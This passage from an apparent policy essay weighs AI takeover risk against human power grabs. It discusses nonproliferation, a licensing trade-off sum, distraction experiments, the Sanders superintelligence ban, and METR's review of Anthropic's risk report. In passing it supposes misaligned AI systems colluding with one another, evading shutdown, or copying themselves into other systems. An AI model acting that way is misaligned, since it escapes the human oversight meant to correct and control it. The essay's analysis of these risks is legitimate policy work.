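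Resilience means strengthening society's ability to withstand and correct harms, whatever their source. Much of it, such as protecting the free press or hardening computer networks, is uncontroversial. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more competition, including from freely available models, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these two measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

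They reject nonproliferation mainly because they think it would fail. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. Criminals would ignore the licences. If most software relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of it at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access to models that safety research needs.

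Part of their case for spreading AI is that it helps defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers do. That may be true in the long run, but the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 suggests that attackers can benefit sooner. Alexander and his colleagues raise the more basic problem that AI helps defenders only if it is on their side. If every side's systems are misaligned, the systems might make a deal with each other.

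They also deny that nonproliferation has to concentrate power. They would rather restrict the big companies first than ban freely available models and leave those companies alone. If the United States and China both agreed to slow down, the danger of takeover would fall, and so would the danger of a company or country pulling ahead of everyone else. And they doubt that a decentralised world responds better to surprises. After a terrorist attack, a government can tighten sanctions much more easily if money moves through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. That is a fair point about speed, but it assumes that citizens can trust the government using the banks.

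#### A sum, and what it leaves out

Suppose a licensing rule would cut the risk of AI takeover by 2 percentage points but raise the risk that people use AI to seize power by 3 points. Let *T* be how bad a takeover would be and *S* how bad a seizure would be. The rule does more good than harm if

$$0.02\,T > 0.03\,S, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad T > 1.5\,S$$

So the rule is worthwhile only if takeover is more than 1.5 times as bad as dictatorship. Someone who expects a takeover to kill everyone, and a dictatorship to end some day, will probably support the rule. Someone who thinks that either would leave people alive but permanently powerless may consider them about equally bad, and so oppose it.

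The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents and poker players can calculate it from the rules, but AI forecasters have neither, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Takeover would have to be 15 times as bad to justify the rule if it cut takeover risk by only 0.2 points, but only 0.15 times as bad if it cut the risk by 20 points.

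The two dangers are also linked, because a ruler who seized power with AI might then lose control of it. Suppose one seizure in five ended that way. The 3 extra points of seizure risk would add 0.6 points of takeover risk, so the rule would cut takeover risk by only 1.4 points and add 2.4 points of risk that a ruler seizes power and keeps control of the AI. For the rule to break even, takeover would have to be about 1.7 times as bad as that kind of seizure.

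The sum also compares the rule only with doing nothing. A better rule might license developers and have independent courts and outside inspectors supervise the licensing body. That could keep most of the 2 points while adding fewer than 3. The sum also leaves out gradual disempowerment and present harms. Including them would raise the question of who bears the harm, because a rule that makes everyone slightly safer might still give the people it harms no say.

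Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the likelihood of AI takeover among those beliefs. Better numbers wouldn't answer this objection. Alexander and his colleagues ask whether rules against AI discrimination would pass the same test. Some probably wouldn't, since people disagree sharply about what counts as discrimination. Governments routinely regulate on disputed grounds, so the objection seems to support demanding stronger reasons for stronger restrictions, not ruling restrictions out.

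### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think that even discussing takeover does harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues the same from the power account, drawing on Meredith Whittaker and the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff. He says that fear of superintelligence directs money to the wrong problems, lets the largest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. Part of his case was that nobody had observed dangerous misalignment. The break-ins have weakened that point, though they were far from a takeover.

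In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalize the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, and find gaps in it. One premise is that such talk increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, since some of it could fund work on them.

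*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct test. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

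Reading about extinction mostly didn't make people worry less about bias and job losses, which is evidence against the charge. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

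In the second experiment, however, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction charge, in which frightening headlines make people worry less about other dangers. But participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the results can't rule out a slow effect from years of coverage. More importantly, a person can rate both dangers highly, but a parliament that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to institutions'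 agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

Alexander and his colleagues offer some evidence on institutions. By their count in 2025, papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI, while they estimated that all companies together employed about 125 alignment researchers. The estimate of 125 is a projection from 2022, so the comparison is rough. Even so, it is hard to believe that fear of extinction had taken resources from research on present harms. These figures are weaker evidence about the attention of ministers and chief executives, which is what the critics mostly have in mind.

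### Three programmes

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined the two accounts in a bill they unveiled in September 2026. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders warned about systems that humanity can't control and about leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In March, he had introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards.

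Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to his office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The agency would monitor leading systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

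The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a test of intelligence and covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. Read literally, it might already apply to the leading models. The second is closer to a test of power and covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The second definition fits the danger better but is harder to apply, because a model that doesn't meet it on an isolated computer might meet it if put in charge of an army's drones.

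If everyone obeyed a complete ban, nobody would have superintelligence, so there would be no conflict over whether a few people or many should control it. That conflict would return if someone secretly built a system, because that person would have no rivals. It would also arise over the less advanced systems that the agency could approve or refuse. Only a month earlier, a California court had ruled that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Defenders of the power account could reasonably ask how that government would use the authority to license every advanced model.

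The AI Now Institute's proposals follow the power account more closely. In 2023 it joined two other advocacy groups in proposing "zero trust" rules for AI, and it returned to the idea in *Artificial Power*. Companies would have to show their products are safe, so regulators wouldn't have to prove harm afterwards. The proposals would ban some uses, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, and stop the dominant cloud computing companies from owning large commercial AI systems. AI Now also wants workers to organise against harmful uses of AI at work. None of this depends on forecasts about superintelligence. Making companies prove safety might also delay a dangerous model, but the proposals concentrate on AI that affects workers and the public. Someone worried about AI takeover would pay at least as much attention to models that a company uses only internally.

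The third programme, in which companies publish assessments of their own risks for outsiders to check, already exists. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It left out job losses and misinformation because it dealt only with catastrophes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Earlier that year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that a previous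 report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research either.

METR's judgement partly supports each side. If the risk of takeover is low for now, a government can justify spending more this year on preventing surveillance and coups. But if the risk is low because models aren't capable enough, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. A defender of the power account could answer that a model's position also limits what it can do, and that companies can control that position. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring make that answer less reassuring.

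### Measures both accounts support

Alexander and his colleagues describe Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies and only 25% opponents". Despite their very different fears, both sides support some of the same measures because these work against more than one danger. Both want companies to disclose more about their systems and report serious incidents, and both want protection for whistleblowers and more international cooperation. They also want better computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to protect against both misuse and misalignment.

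| Measure | Use against misaligned AI | Use against people who abuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results and safety rules | Outsiders can spot dangerous behaviour or weak tests | Outsiders can see who may use a system and for what |
| Reporting incidents | Other companies can fix a fault before a stronger model repeats it | Regulators can notice patterns of abuse |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Staff can reveal that managers ignored a failed test | Staff can reveal a secret loyalty or an unlawful order |
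| Securing models and networks | A model has fewer ways to copy itself or break into other systems | Spies and criminals have fewer ways to steal a model or attack with one |

California put several of these measures into law in September 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. People could support the act whether they expected a catastrophe to come from a machine or from a person.

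Slowing an international AI race would also reduce the danger on both accounts. Rendall and colleagues argue that a contest between the United States and China raises the risk of war as well as the risk of losing control of AI, and that even a country willing to accept those risks might lose the race. They don't think China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, which leaves room for an agreement. A defender of the power account could support such an agreement without believing superintelligence is possible, because races also push armies and companies to use AI before they have tested it properly.

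The agreement has limits. Companies can use security as an excuse for secrecy, and tight security may also shut out the researchers who would check their models. Reports are useful only if someone can act on them. METR can publish its doubts about a company's safety case, but it can't delay the model's release. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is very little to a company that spends billions on computers.
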